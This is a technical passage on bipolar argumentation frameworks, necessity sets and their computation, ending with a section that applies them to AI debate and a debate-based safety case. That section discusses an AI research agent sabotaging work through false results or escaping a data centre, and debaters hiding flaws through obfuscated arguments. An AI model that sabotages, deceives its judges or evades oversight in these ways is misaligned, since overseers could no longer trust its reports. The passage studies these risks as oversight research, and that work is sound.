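They state this theorem for labellings, where it has an exception. In the archive example with the secretary, their definitions permit a complete labelling in which the diary, the letter and the claim about Rome are all undecided. This labelling is not a partial stable model, because the third step makes both documents false. The program gives the right answer here, and it agrees with the extension-based version of the semantics.

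The translation also works in reverse. Each rule of a program becomes an argument that needs at least one rule deriving each of its positive conditions. Every rule that derives one of its negated conditions attacks it. Before translating, the modeller removes any rule with a positive condition that no rule can derive, and removes underivable negated conditions from the remaining rules. For Liverpool's title, the translation produces the same two versions of the claim as Cohen and colleagues' split, but an argument that relies on the title can now have both versions as a necessity set.

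Alfano and colleagues give simpler rules for pairwise links. With necessary support, an argument's conditions are its supporters and the absence of its attackers. With deductive support, its conditions include whatever it supports, so the rule for E1 would be "e1 :- s3, not z." This rule constrains what can be accepted together rather than deriving the cameras from the weight limit. In 2020 they proved that these programs have the same partial stable models as the programs obtained by first adding the indirect attacks. In the tennis example with necessary support, "the court is wet if it rains" gives the same result as "the court is wet if there is no wind", though the reason appears only in the first rule.

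### Choosing how to compute the result

The modeller should first look for cycles made up of attacks, necessity links or both. If there are none, the bottom-up pass is enough, and no translation or solver is needed. The pass uses each link once, so even a graph with thousands of claims is easy to evaluate.

If there are cycles, the difficulty depends on the semantics. For pairwise supports, Alfano and colleagues showed in 2024 that the questions are exactly as hard as in Dung's framework:

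| Question about one claim | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in some preferred or stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

They also list membership in every complete extension as coNP-complete, but this must be a mistake. The grounded extension is the smallest complete one, so a claim belongs to all of them exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension, which takes polynomial time to check. Their upper bounds rest on general results about logic programs, so the bounds also apply to necessity sets, whose programs are only slightly larger than the frameworks.

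An answer-set solver such as clingo is well suited to computing stable extensions because it searches for stable models of this kind of program. If the cameras work but the budget covers only one means of enforcement, the program has two stable models, and the modeller can use the solver to find the claims that both share, including S3 and C. To compute preferred or complete extensions, the modeller must rewrite the program further.

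A single self-attacking argument that nothing else attacks rules out every stable model, even if it is in a part of the graph unrelated to C. An answer of "no stable model" therefore does not mean that C is rejected, and the modeller should use grounded or preferred semantics instead.

A SAT solver, which looks for truth values that satisfy a formula, also works when the necessity links contain no cycle. In the formula, each claim is true exactly when all its attackers are false and each of its necessity sets has a true member. Circular support causes the same error here as with the failure nodes, because "a exactly when b" is satisfied if both are true. The modeller then has to discard the circular solutions or add constraints that exclude them.

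### Software for support relations

ASPARTIX turns an attack-only framework into an answer-set program and passes it to a solver. Alfano and colleagues noted in 2020 that ASPARTIX also handled some extended frameworks, including one where arguments can attack attacks. A modeller can give ASPARTIX a graph with failure nodes if the supports contain no cycle.

In his bachelor's thesis, *Implementation of Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks using Answer Set Programming*, Wagener found existing encodings for general support but none for the deductive, necessary or evidential readings. He built a solver for those three based on ASPARTIX and compared its performance with that of an existing Java implementation. He also discusses another tool, TweetyProject, a collection of Java libraries for reasoning. His frameworks have pairwise links, so none of the three readings gives the right verdicts on both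 C and S3. For the bridge, the eleven rules above are a better starting point than this kind of bipolar solver.

Programs change, and two of them may use the word "support" for different relations. A modeller can find out what a given version does by running a few small cases with known answers under grounded semantics:

| Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Bridge with all nine claims | C in |
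| Bridge with Y withdrawn | S1 and S3 in, C out |
| Bridge with W added | S3 and C out |
| Diary and letter need each other | both out, the claim about Rome in |
| Verified handwriting sample added | both in, the claim about Rome out |
| Secretary wrote the sample | both out, the claim about Rome in |

A tool that passes the first three tests and fails the fourth probably uses failure nodes or something equivalent, and is safe to use on graphs without circular support. The last test detects tools that check for support cycles only once, before any argument has been defeated.

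### Splitting frameworks with joint supports

Large frameworks with joint attacks and joint deductive supports (BSAFs) need a different method, because the number of sets to search can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. Berthold and colleagues (2026) split such a framework into two parts, solve the first, use the result to adjust the second, and then solve the second.

The cut must be made so that attacks cross only from the first part to the second, and supports only from the second to the first. Under deductive support, rejecting a claim means rejecting its supporters, so the part that contains the claim comes first. This is the opposite of the order for necessity sets, where subclaims come before the claims that need them.

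In the load test example, L attacks C, and S1, S2 and S3 jointly support C. The first part can be {L, C} and the second {S1, S2, S3}. The first part has one preferred extension, {L}. Since C is out, the second part must not accept all three subclaims. Berthold and colleagues enforce this by adding a dummy argument that the three subclaims jointly support and that can never be accepted. The second part then has three preferred extensions, each with two subclaims, and adding L to each gives the three preferred extensions of the whole framework.

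The method makes other adjustments for attacks that cross the cut. It first enlarges the source of each attack to include everything that source supports, since defeating any of those arguments also answers the attack. If the first part defeats an argument in the second, the method keeps that argument in the graph and marks it as defeated, because deleting it would also delete the constraint on its supporters. If the first part leaves an attack undecided, the method adds a self-attacking dummy argument to keep it undecided in the second.

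Berthold and colleagues prove that splitting finds exactly the admissible sets, complete extensions and stable extensions. For preferred and grounded semantics, every result it returns is correct, but it can miss some. In the bridge example, if the modeller puts S1 in the first part with L and C, that part has the single preferred extension {L, S1}. The second part can then add S2 or S3 but not both, so the method returns {L, S1, S2} and {L, S1, S3} and misses {L, S2, S3}. An engineer who relied on this output would conclude that the steel inspection, S1, was beyond doubt, when it appears in both extensions only because of where the modeller cut the graph. Keeping all the members of a supporting set in the same part avoids the problem here, but to get a complete list of preferred extensions, the modeller should compute all the admissible sets by splitting and then select the largest.

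## Checking a model against structured arguments and human readers

A solver can compute the extensions correctly and still return a wrong verdict if the graph is wrong. One way to find such faults is to replace the nodes with real arguments built from stated premises and rules, and see whether the graph still gives the right answers. *On support relations in abstract argumentation as abstractions of inferential relations* (Prakken, 2014) applied this test to several frameworks with support. Prakken reasoned that the value of an abstract model depends on how many realistic cases fit it. Dung's framework does well by this standard, since several existing logics are special cases of it.

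### Arguments built from premises and rules

Prakken took his real arguments from ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments. The modeller supplies premises and rules. Premises are either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only make theirs plausible. An argument is either a single premise or the result of applying a rule to the conclusions of smaller arguments, which are its *subarguments*.

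Suppose the engineers argue from three ordinary premises, about the steel, the piers and the weight limit, and use a defeasible rule to conclude that the bridge can reopen. Critics can attack this argument in three ways:

- *Undermining* targets an ordinary premise, as the survey does when it indicates that the piers have moved.
- *Rebutting* targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule, as the failed load test does.
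- *Undercutting* targets the use of a defeasible rule, as the critic does who points out that nobody has checked the deck.

An undercutting attack always succeeds. Rebutting and undermining attacks fail if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. Prakken calls a successful attack a defeat. An argument that defeats a subargument also defeats every argument built on it.

To test a framework with support, Prakken interprets "a supports b" as "a is a subargument of b". He then applies the framework's own rules and compares the resulting extensions with those of ASPIC+. He does not count a match obtained by leaving out all the support links, because a framework that extends Dung's could pass trivially that way.

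### Which frameworks pass

Bipolar frameworks that use only direct and secondary attacks pass the check against structured arguments, because a secondary attack has the same effect as defeating a subargument in ASPIC+. The subargument relation is therefore a realistic case of necessary support.

Evidential systems also pass the check against structured arguments. In Prakken's translation, the special argument η supports every single-premise argument, and all the smaller parts of a larger argument jointly support it. He proved that the extensions match under preferred semantics, provided that no argument both supports and attacks another.

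Frameworks with supported attacks fail when checked against structured arguments in ASPIC+. Prakken's first counterexample is the standard one about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. ASPIC+ gives two preferred extensions, which disagree about whether Nixon was a pacifist but agree that he was a Quaker and a Republican. With supported attacks, "Nixon was a Quaker" attacks the argument that he was not a pacifist, so nobody can accept both. But both can be true, because the rule about Quakers allows exceptions.

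A defender of supported attacks could reply that being a Quaker is not sufficient for being a pacifist, so the link between them is not deductive. Prakken therefore gave a second counterexample that uses only strict logic.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

Prakken's second example has the premises p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), all equally strong. They could be the statements of three witnesses:

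- P: Ann was in the library at nine.
- Q: Ben was in the library at nine.
- R: Ann and Ben were not both in the library at nine.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Each pair also yields a further argument by strict logic.

| Argument | Conclusion | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| PQ, from P and Q | Ann and Ben were both in the library | R, PR, QR |
| PR, from P and R | Ben was not in the library | Q, PQ, QR |
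| QR, from Q and R | Ann was not in the library | P, PQ, PR |

With these six arguments, the preferred extensions in ASPIC+ are {P, Q, PQ}, {P, R, PR} and {Q, R, QR}. Each contains two witnesses' statements and the conclusion that follows from them, and the third witness's statement is rejected.

Adding supported attacks makes P attack R, because P is a subargument of PQ and PQ defeats R. No extension can then contain both P and R, although an investigator could reasonably believe those two witnesses and conclude that Ben was somewhere else.

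The other supported attacks add more conflicts. P attacks Q through PR, and Q attacks R through PQ, so no two witnesses can be believed together. P even attacks PQ, because P supports PR, which defeats PQ. All fifteen pairs of these six arguments now conflict. Under the semantics that Prakken tested, the preferred extensions are {PQ}, {PR} and {QR}. An investigator could therefore accept that Ann and Ben were both in the library without accepting that Ann was there.

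A deductive link from P to PQ is wrong because P alone is not sufficient for PQ. Someone who rejects PQ can keep P and reject Q, and Prakken objects that the abstract notion of deductive support neglects this possibility. The bridge example had the same fault when each subclaim had its own deductive link to C. A single deductive link from the set {P, Q} to PQ, with corresponding links for the other two pairs, makes {P, R, PR} acceptable again. So for conjunctive subclaims, the counterexample counts against pairwise deductive links, not against deductive support in general.

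In reply to this kind of test, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex say they intended bipolar frameworks for debates, in which people put forward their own arguments, and not for deriving arguments from a fixed body of information. Prakken answers that the comparison is still a fair way to judge what the frameworks contribute. He leaves open whether some other kind of structured argument would fit supported attacks.

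The test assumes that ASPIC+'s verdicts are correct, and it applies only to nodes that are full arguments. It therefore doesn't cover the bridge example, where each node is a single claim that can have several arguments for it.

### Being part of an argument or giving a reason for its premise

Prakken addresses the reply about debates in *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*. John says that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary adds that Nixon was a Quaker because he regularly attended a Quaker church. Bob objects that Nixon went only to please his wife.

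Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex would give John's and Mary's arguments separate nodes and join them with a support link, since Mary is not revising what John said. On this view, her argument gives a reason for his premise but is not part of his argument. John's argument may therefore still hold without Mary's, which it could not do if hers were one of its parts.

If a modeller lets Bob's objection make a secondary attack on John's argument, John's argument fails even if the listener already knew that Nixon was a Quaker. Prakken asks why John should take the blame for Mary's poor attempt to help. But if Bob's objection never affects John's argument, the support link has no effect, even for a listener who believed John's premise only because of Mary.

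Secondary attacks also give the wrong result when an argument has two supporters. Prakken gives an abstract example that applies to the bridge case. Someone argues that the bridge can reopen, two other people support the argument, and a critic shows that the cameras are broken.

| Premises of the main argument | One supporter | The other supporter | Should the main argument fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
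| the steel passed inspection; the weight limit will be enforced | a certificate shows that the steel passed | cameras will enforce the limit | yes, unless the listener accepts the second premise anyway |
| the weight limit will be enforced | a weigh station will enforce the limit | cameras will enforce the limit | no |

Both rows produce the same graph, in which two arguments support the main argument and one of those supporters is attacked. Secondary attacks therefore defeat the main argument in both rows, which is wrong for the second.

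Prakken solves this by combining the arguments. If the conclusion of one argument is a premise of another, the modeller makes a new version of the second argument in which the first replaces the bare premise. If the conclusion is an intermediate step in the second argument, the new version uses the first argument to reach that step. The modeller continues until there are no new combinations.

In the second row, this gives three versions of the argument for reopening the bridge. The original simply assumes that someone will enforce the limit. Of the two longer versions, one relies on the weigh station and the other on the cameras. The critic defeats only the camera version. The person evaluating the debate then decides whether to accept the original version's assumption without further argument. If so, it becomes an axiom and the original version is enough. If not, the evaluator deletes it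 and only the two longer versions remain.

The evaluator can also add arguments that nobody stated. For example, if two people gave separate weak reasons for the same claim, the evaluator can write a new rule that uses both. Such a rule can represent convergent premises that persuade only in combination.

Combining arguments can change their strength. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest rule, attaching a weak argument for one of its premises weakens the whole. An argument that wins a conflict when its premise is taken for granted may therefore no longer win once someone supports that premise with a weak argument.

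The number of versions also grows quickly. With ten premises and two supporting arguments for each, the main argument has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, because each premise can be left unsupported or supported in either of two ways. Even after the evaluator has deleted every version with an unsupported premise, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 remain.

Prakken concludes that his analysis casts doubt on purely abstract models of debate. He notes that the problem does not arise in the same way in abstract dialectical frameworks, which evaluate statements instead of arguments. Necessity sets also avoid the error, since they record that either the cameras or the weigh station is enough. But the modeller has to read the premises to know which supporters belong in one set, so an abstract graph is accurate only if that reading is.

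### Separating attacks from dependencies

Liao (2026), in *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks*, keeps the subargument relation in the graph instead of turning it into attacks. His framework has a set of arguments, a relation for direct attacks and a relation that links each argument to its immediate parts. Consider a dispute about a freezer, which has the same structure as his main example:

- a: the thermometer reading was correct;
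- b: the freezer therefore overheated;
- c: the maintenance log records no overheating;
- d: the log is therefore unreliable;
- e: the log shows that the thermometer was faulty.

Argument a is part of b, and both b and c are parts of d. Argument e attacks a, and d attacks e.

In Liao's framework, a set defends an argument if it answers every attack on the argument or on any of its parts. It can do so by attacking the attacker or one of the attacker's parts. An admissible set must also contain every part of each of its members.

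To flatten the graph, the modeller adds the secondary attacks from e to b and d, and deletes the part links. Liao proved that flattening preserves the complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions. Here the complete extensions are {c}, {c, e} and {a, b, c, d}. Argument c has no attacker, so it belongs to every complete extension. However, Liao gives only one complete extension for a graph of this form, and it contains just the argument in the position of e.

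Flattening loses information even though the extensions match. The flattened graph shows three equally direct attacks from e, so a reader cannot tell that the dispute is about the thermometer. The set {d} also becomes admissible, although nobody could reasonably conclude that the log is unreliable without accepting the grounds for it.

Losing the support links can produce wrong verdicts when new arguments are added. Suppose someone shows that the thermometer was unplugged. In the original graph, this new argument defeats a and therefore b and d, so e is accepted. If the modeller adds only the attack on a to the flattened graph, b and d can still be accepted together in a preferred extension, because d still defeats e. The modeller should therefore keep the graph with its support links as the master copy and regenerate the indirect attacks after each change.

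Some links have no effect on the flattened graph. For example, nothing attacks c, so that graph would be the same if c were not part of d.

Liao uses the part links to explain why an argument is accepted. An explanation is a smallest set that contains all the argument's parts, whatever is needed to defend them, and the parts of those defenders. The explanation for d is {a, b, c, d}. He proved that no procedure can always recover such explanations from the flattened graph alone. The part links don't make extensions harder to compute, but finding the smallest explanations can take exponential time.

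Every part in this framework is required, so it cannot represent a case where either of two parts is enough. A modeller would have to give the camera argument and the weigh-station argument separate nodes, as in ASPIC+.

### Rejecting a claim that nobody attacks

All methods that use complete extensions accept an argument if it has no attacker and has everything it needs. Human readers are often stricter. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, by Müller, Vesic and Yun, gives the example of a violin that must be a Stradivarius because Alex says so, and must be expensive because it is a Stradivarius. A reader may suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins. This suspicion is a reason not to accept Alex's claim, even though it is not a counterargument that belongs in the graph.

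Müller (2024) points out in *Arguing with Doubt* that offering evidence to support an unattacked argument is useful only if people can doubt the argument instead of having to accept it.

In the 2026 framework, each argument has a set of premises and a conclusion. A set of arguments supports another argument if every premise of that argument appears somewhere in the set, as a premise or a conclusion. Joint support therefore follows from the content of the arguments, so the modeller does not have to draw it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is incompatible with the other's premises or conclusion, or with the step between them.

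An acceptable set of arguments must be admissible and must also respect support, in one of two senses:

- A *strongly coherent* set contains every argument it supports, unless the set includes information that undercuts the step to the conclusion.
- A *weakly coherent* set has to contain such an argument only if it also defends the argument against all attackers.

We can model the bridge example as one argument from S1, S2 and S3 to C, with each subclaim also treated as an argument. A reader who doubts that the piers are still in place (S2) can accept S1 and S3 without accepting the argument for C, but a reader who accepts all three subclaims has to accept that argument too. Any argument against S2 directly attacks the argument for C, because S2 is one of its premises.

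The two senses differ when the load test indicates that the bridge is unsafe. Under strong coherence, a reader who accepts the load test has to give up at least one subclaim, as with joint deductive support. Under weak coherence, the reader can keep all three and reject C, as with necessity sets. If the reader also accepts that checking the deck was essential and nobody did it, the reader can keep the three subclaims without accepting C in both senses, because the missing check undercuts the step to C.

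Müller, Vesic and Yun also let readers state their positions as sets of sentences, which can be easier to read than sets of arguments. For example, someone might believe that the violin is an expensive Stradivarius but distrust Alex. Written as a set of arguments, this position contains only the step from "Stradivarius" to "expensive", so it isn't obvious what the person believes about the violin. The two forms correspond as long as the framework includes enough single-sentence arguments to show the conflicts between sentences.

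They call their notion of doubt "very generous" because a reader can doubt any sentence that does not follow from what the reader already accepts. The empty position is always coherent, so no argument can oblige anyone to reopen the bridge. They suggest adding a common ground of sentences that every reader accepts unless someone attacks them, and Müller's thesis develops a version of this. In an evidential system, by contrast, the modeller decides in advance which claims need backing. The framework with doubt seems more useful for mapping what different readers could reasonably believe than for reaching one verdict.

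### How people judge arguments in dialogues

These tests compare one formal theory with another, so they do not show whether ordinary readers see support links. Müller's thesis cites a study by Koszowy and colleagues of six collections of debates, in which 62% of the relations between claims were inferences, 23% were rephrasings and 15% were conflicts. Müller acknowledges that many of the inferences may occur inside arguments, where an attack-only graph represents them implicitly, so these figures alone do not show that a separate support relation is needed.

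Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, questioned readers directly about two dialogues on flu vaccines, which they wrote using information from public health websites in the United States and Britain. Two fictional speakers discuss whether hospital staff need the vaccine in one dialogue and whether it is safe for children in the other. Each dialogue had five steps, and earlier statements stayed visible as new ones appeared.

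At every step, the participants did three things:

- They rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, or answered that they did not know.
- They explained their ratings, including any changes of mind.
- They judged how pairs of statements were related. The options were a good or somewhat good reason for, a good or somewhat good reason against, related in some way they could not specify, or unrelated.

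Polberg and Hunter recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened them with a language exercise, two attention checks and a comprehension test. They kept 80 of the 156 entries, 40 for each dialogue. Eleven people completed both, so the sample contained 69 people. At the end of the task, participants marked which statements they had already known about.

The results favour a support relation, because defence in Dung's sense does not always explain the positive relations that participants saw between statements. Participants also saw attacks that Polberg and Hunter had not intended, many of which matched known kinds of indirect attack. They disagreed about the structure of the same dialogue, and sometimes recognised that two statements were connected but could not say how. They relied on their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose, and new, correct information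 did not always change their minds. The last two findings fit the idea that a reader may reject an unattacked argument out of doubt.

Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory and its results as indicative. The sample was small, and both dialogues concerned a single topic on which many people already have opinions. The match with indirect attacks is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Polberg and Hunter did not fix one reading of support in advance. They looked for any existing notion that could reproduce the participants' answers, and with so many kinds of indirect attack available, we should expect some matches.

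The questions also did not establish which kind of support participants had in mind. "A good reason for" does not distinguish a necessary condition from a sufficient one, and participants judged statements only in pairs. In the dialogue about children, one statement is that the vaccine contains mercury compounds, and another is that these compounds are poisonous, so the vaccine is not safe. The case against the vaccine needs both statements, but participants could not report this. The study therefore gives a reason to include support in a model, but not to prefer necessity sets, joint links or any other way of combining supporters.

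A later study could test this by telling readers that one subclaim has failed and asking whether the main claim still stands. Müller, Vesic and Yun also leave testing whether their treatment of doubt matches how ordinary people reason to future experiments.

### Symptoms of a wrong model

A modeller can look for most of these faults without a formal test by refuting one claim at a time and asking a reader who knows the subject whether the new labels make sense.

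| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A claim stays in after something it needs has failed | a missing requirement, or a deductive link where a necessary one belongs | give the claim a necessity set for that requirement |
| A claim falls when one of two sufficient alternatives fails | separate necessary links from the alternatives | put the alternatives in one necessity set |
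| An objection to a claim refutes all its subclaims at once | a deductive link from each subclaim, though only the whole group is sufficient | use one joint link from the group |
| Two compatible claims never appear in the same extension | supported attacks from links that are not sufficient | check whether each supporter really is sufficient by itself |
| An argument falls because someone else's defence of its premise was poor | a reason for a premise drawn as part of the argument | let the evaluator decide whether the premise needs that reason |
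| A new objection to a subclaim has no effect on the main claim | indirect attacks left over from an earlier version of the graph | generate the indirect attacks again |
| Two claims are in only because each supports the other | a translation that does not exclude circular support | require support from outside the cycle, or merge the claims if they are equivalent |
| An argument attacks itself, though nobody drew that attack | conflicting requirements, or a wrong link | check the links, then consider whether the claim is impossible |

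## Evaluating AI debate trees with subclaims

One engineer can check all nine claims in the bridge example, but an AI system's argument may have thousands of steps, too many for the people who train the system to read. Debate is one proposed way to judge such an argument. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking claims into subclaims, and a less capable judge decides who won. The subclaims form a tree like the one for the bridge, but the judge examines only a small part of it.

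### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum debate game. Two debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

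"AI Safety via Debate" first gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. These four statements form a chain in which each one attacks the one before it. By Dung's rules, the express service is in, the passport objection is out, Bali is in and Alaska is out, so Bob wins. A debater who switches to a new line of argument, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses.

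In another example, Alice claims there are a certain number of primes up to some large number, and her subclaims are how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test, whereas checking the whole count directly would mean testing every number in the range.

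Irving and colleagues proved that perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE through debate, even if the judge is limited to polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge can handle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check.

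### Playing the bridge example

In the proof, a debate is a formula in which "there is a move for Alice" alternates with "for every move by Bob". Alice should choose at each OR, because an OR is true if she can find one option that holds. Bob should choose at each AND, because an AND is true if he cannot find a part that fails.

These choices give a game for any graph with necessity sets and no cycles. One player defends a claim and the other challenges it. The challenger has two kinds of move:

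- Choose one of the claim's necessity sets. The defender then chooses a member of that set and defends it.
- Choose an attacker of the claim. The players then swap roles, and the challenger has to defend the attacker.

A challenger with no move loses. The defender can always win if the claim is labelled in, and the challenger can always win if it is labelled out, because the moves match the labelling rules for necessity sets.

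Suppose Alice defends C, the claim that the bridge can reopen. Bob starts by choosing one of its three subclaims.

| Bob contests | How the play continues | All nine claims | Y withdrawn | W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Bob has no objection to the steel inspection | Alice wins | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| S2 | Bob cites the survey (X), and Alice needs the knocked marker (Y) to answer it | Alice wins | Bob wins | Alice wins |
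| S3 | Alice chooses the weigh station (E2), and Bob needs its closure (W) to answer her | Alice wins | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Bob needs to win only one row, so a single win for him in a column means that C is out. In the last row, Alice could choose the cameras instead, but she would lose to Z, the claim that they are broken.

Circular support can make the game endless. For example, Alice might defend the diary by citing the letter, then defend the letter by citing the diary. If the rules count an endless run of support moves as a loss for the defender, both documents are correctly labelled out. An endless exchange of attacks should be a draw, which leaves the claim undecided under grounded semantics.

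### One path through the tree

Suppose a claim depends on three subclaims, each of those depends on three more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level has 3⁴ = 81 claims, and the top claim depends on all of them. In a single debate, Bob chooses one subclaim at each of the four levels, so the judge rules on only one of the 81.

Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. The best opening move depends on every game that could follow, but one game between strong players is still evidence about which opening is better. The strength of that evidence depends on the players' skill. If exactly one of the 81 claims is false, Bob wins every debate if he can find it, but only one in 81 on average if he guesses.

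This can mislead anyone who turns a debate transcript into a graph. Most of Alice's subclaims have no attacker in the transcript, so they are labelled in. But Bob may have left them unchallenged only because the game allowed him to pursue just one. The label of C then depends on whether he chose well. A modeller can test that by running more debates on the same claim and adding their objections to the graph.

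### Which move creates which link

| Move | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| Alice breaks a claim into subclaims that must all hold | one necessity set for each subclaim |
| Alice offers a way to establish a subclaim | a member of that subclaim's necessity set |
| Bob chooses a subclaim to contest | no new link |
| Bob gives a counterargument | an attack |
| Bob objects that the subclaims do not suffice | an attack on the sufficiency subclaim, S4 in the bridge example |
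| The judge rules on a claim at the bottom | the label of that claim |

In the formal protocols, debaters do not argue about whether the subclaims are sufficient. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on an *aggregator*, a simple function that calculates the answer to a question from the answers to its parts. If the aggregator rejects a proposed set of subclaims, the debater who proposed it immediately loses. The aggregator plays the same role as the acceptance condition in an abstract dialectical framework.

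However, an aggregator has stronger implications than necessity sets do. If the aggregator is an AND, one false subclaim makes the original claim false. In the bridge graph, a claim can be *out* merely because the case for it has failed, so a modeller should apply the formal results only where refuting a subclaim would refute the claim.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It considers the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would use debate to train the agent to be honest.

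The sketch uses a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence", which translates well into a graph with necessity sets:

| Element of the safety case | Counterpart in the graph |
|---|---|
| Decomposition of a claim into subclaims | one necessity set for each subclaim |
| Side-claim explaining why the subclaims are adequate | one more necessity set, as for S4 |
| Deductive decomposition, which needs no side-claim | joint deductive support, as well as the necessity sets |
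| Evidence | a node that the claim needs |
| Defeater, a possible fact that would undermine the evidence | an attack |

The main claim in the sketch's branch on debate is that a system that plays the debate game almost perfectly will make few mistakes. This rests on a comparison with a hypothetical procedure, M, which expands every argument and counterargument and puts every path to a simulated human judge. M corresponds to labelling the whole tree from the bottom up and would take too much computation to run. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same results from single paths.

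The branch therefore needs the answers from debate to match slightly altered answers from M, and those answers to be mostly true. The second of these claims has three subclaims:

- Trees of arguments are a good way to find the truth.
- The simulated judges are accurate enough.
- Small errors in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the result, a property that Buhl and colleagues call stability.

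A side-claim is that there are no further problems, and the evidence would be that people had looked hard enough for them. A similar side-claim elsewhere in the sketch is that the agent could do harm only through sabotaged papers, malicious code or escape from the data centre.

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank because they don't yet know how to support it. Under Dung's rules the subclaim would be accepted, since nothing attacks it. If the modeller gives it an empty necessity set instead, it is not accepted, and neither is any claim above it, including the claim that the agent is safe. This result matches their judgement that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also suggest that safety may not require stability, because their chosen protocol returns no answer when stability fails. A modeller who accepts this would remove the stability requirement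 from the case for safety and keep it in the case for usefulness.

The way a modeller represents a defeater affects who bears the burden of proof. If the modeller draws it as an ordinary attacker, it defeats its target even when it is merely possible. That seems right for a safety case, where developers must explain what they have done about each defeater. In a debate where critics must prove their objections, the modeller would give each defeater a necessity set for its evidence.

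One of the defeaters is that Alice might use a term in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the argument is invalid. A debate that follows one subclaim at each level cannot expose this. In a graph, the fault would appear as an attack between two subclaims or on the claim that they suffice. The protocol in the sketch does not penalize inconsistency between claims at the same level, but Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano added to debate in 2020, does.

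The subclaim about judges depends on experiments, and the results so far are mixed. In Irving and colleagues' first test, debate raised an image classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the classifier could see only six pixels. Buhl and colleagues report that later studies found gains when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when the difference in information was small or absent. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested judges who were less capable than the debaters. The judges were right 49.2% of the time with standard debate, and 62.1% when the two systems instead cooperated to find the premise, inference or subquestion behind their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers. However, Jiang and colleagues assume both systems are mostly honest, and safety cases have to cover systems that are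 not.

### A hundred subclaims that are each 99% likely

Buhl and colleagues treat every claim as true or false, but say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. The difference is large when a claim has many requirements. If a claim needs a hundred independent subclaims and each is 99% likely, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An evaluation with only the labels in, out and undecided cannot show this. If 99% is enough to accept each subclaim, all hundred are labelled in, and so is the claim that depends on them, even though it is more likely false than true.

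Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem with far fewer claims. They studied a small fragment, with seven required components, of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in judgements about future events. With a hundred components, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

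These figures assume independence. Without independence, a hundred subclaims that are each 99% likely could all be true with any probability from 0 to 99%. The probability is 99% if they are always all true or all false, for example because they all depend on the same gauge. It is 0 if exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Barrett and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the components. A hundred doubts of 1% add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence in the conclusion.

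Alternative supporters, by contrast, raise the chance that a claim has support. If cameras and a weigh station each have an independent 90% chance of being available, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be. Barrett and colleagues suggest that giving a claim several different supporting arguments might make high confidence easier to reach. The labels don't show this benefit either, since S3 is labelled "in" whether it has one accepted supporter or five.

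### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debater can also cheat by exploiting the case where exactly one subclaim is false but nobody knows which. Alice can break an easy question into hard subclaims so that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters.

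In her example, x is the product of two very large primes. A fast procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but to win he has to choose an interval that contains a factor, and Alice can then divide that interval again. If he guesses among q subclaims at each of d levels, and only one path leads to a flaw, his chance of following it is 1/qᵈ.

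A graph with joint deductive support can represent what Bob knows in this example, which is that at least one subclaim is false, without identifying which one. Suppose the result of the Miller–Rabin test attacks the claim that x is prime. The test result is then in, the claim is out, and each preferred extension leaves out the subclaim about one of the intervals. Bob can't use this knowledge in the debate because the rules require him to name a subclaim. The rules could allow him to present the test here, but in harder cases he may disbelieve Alice because of an intuition that he can't explain to a judge.

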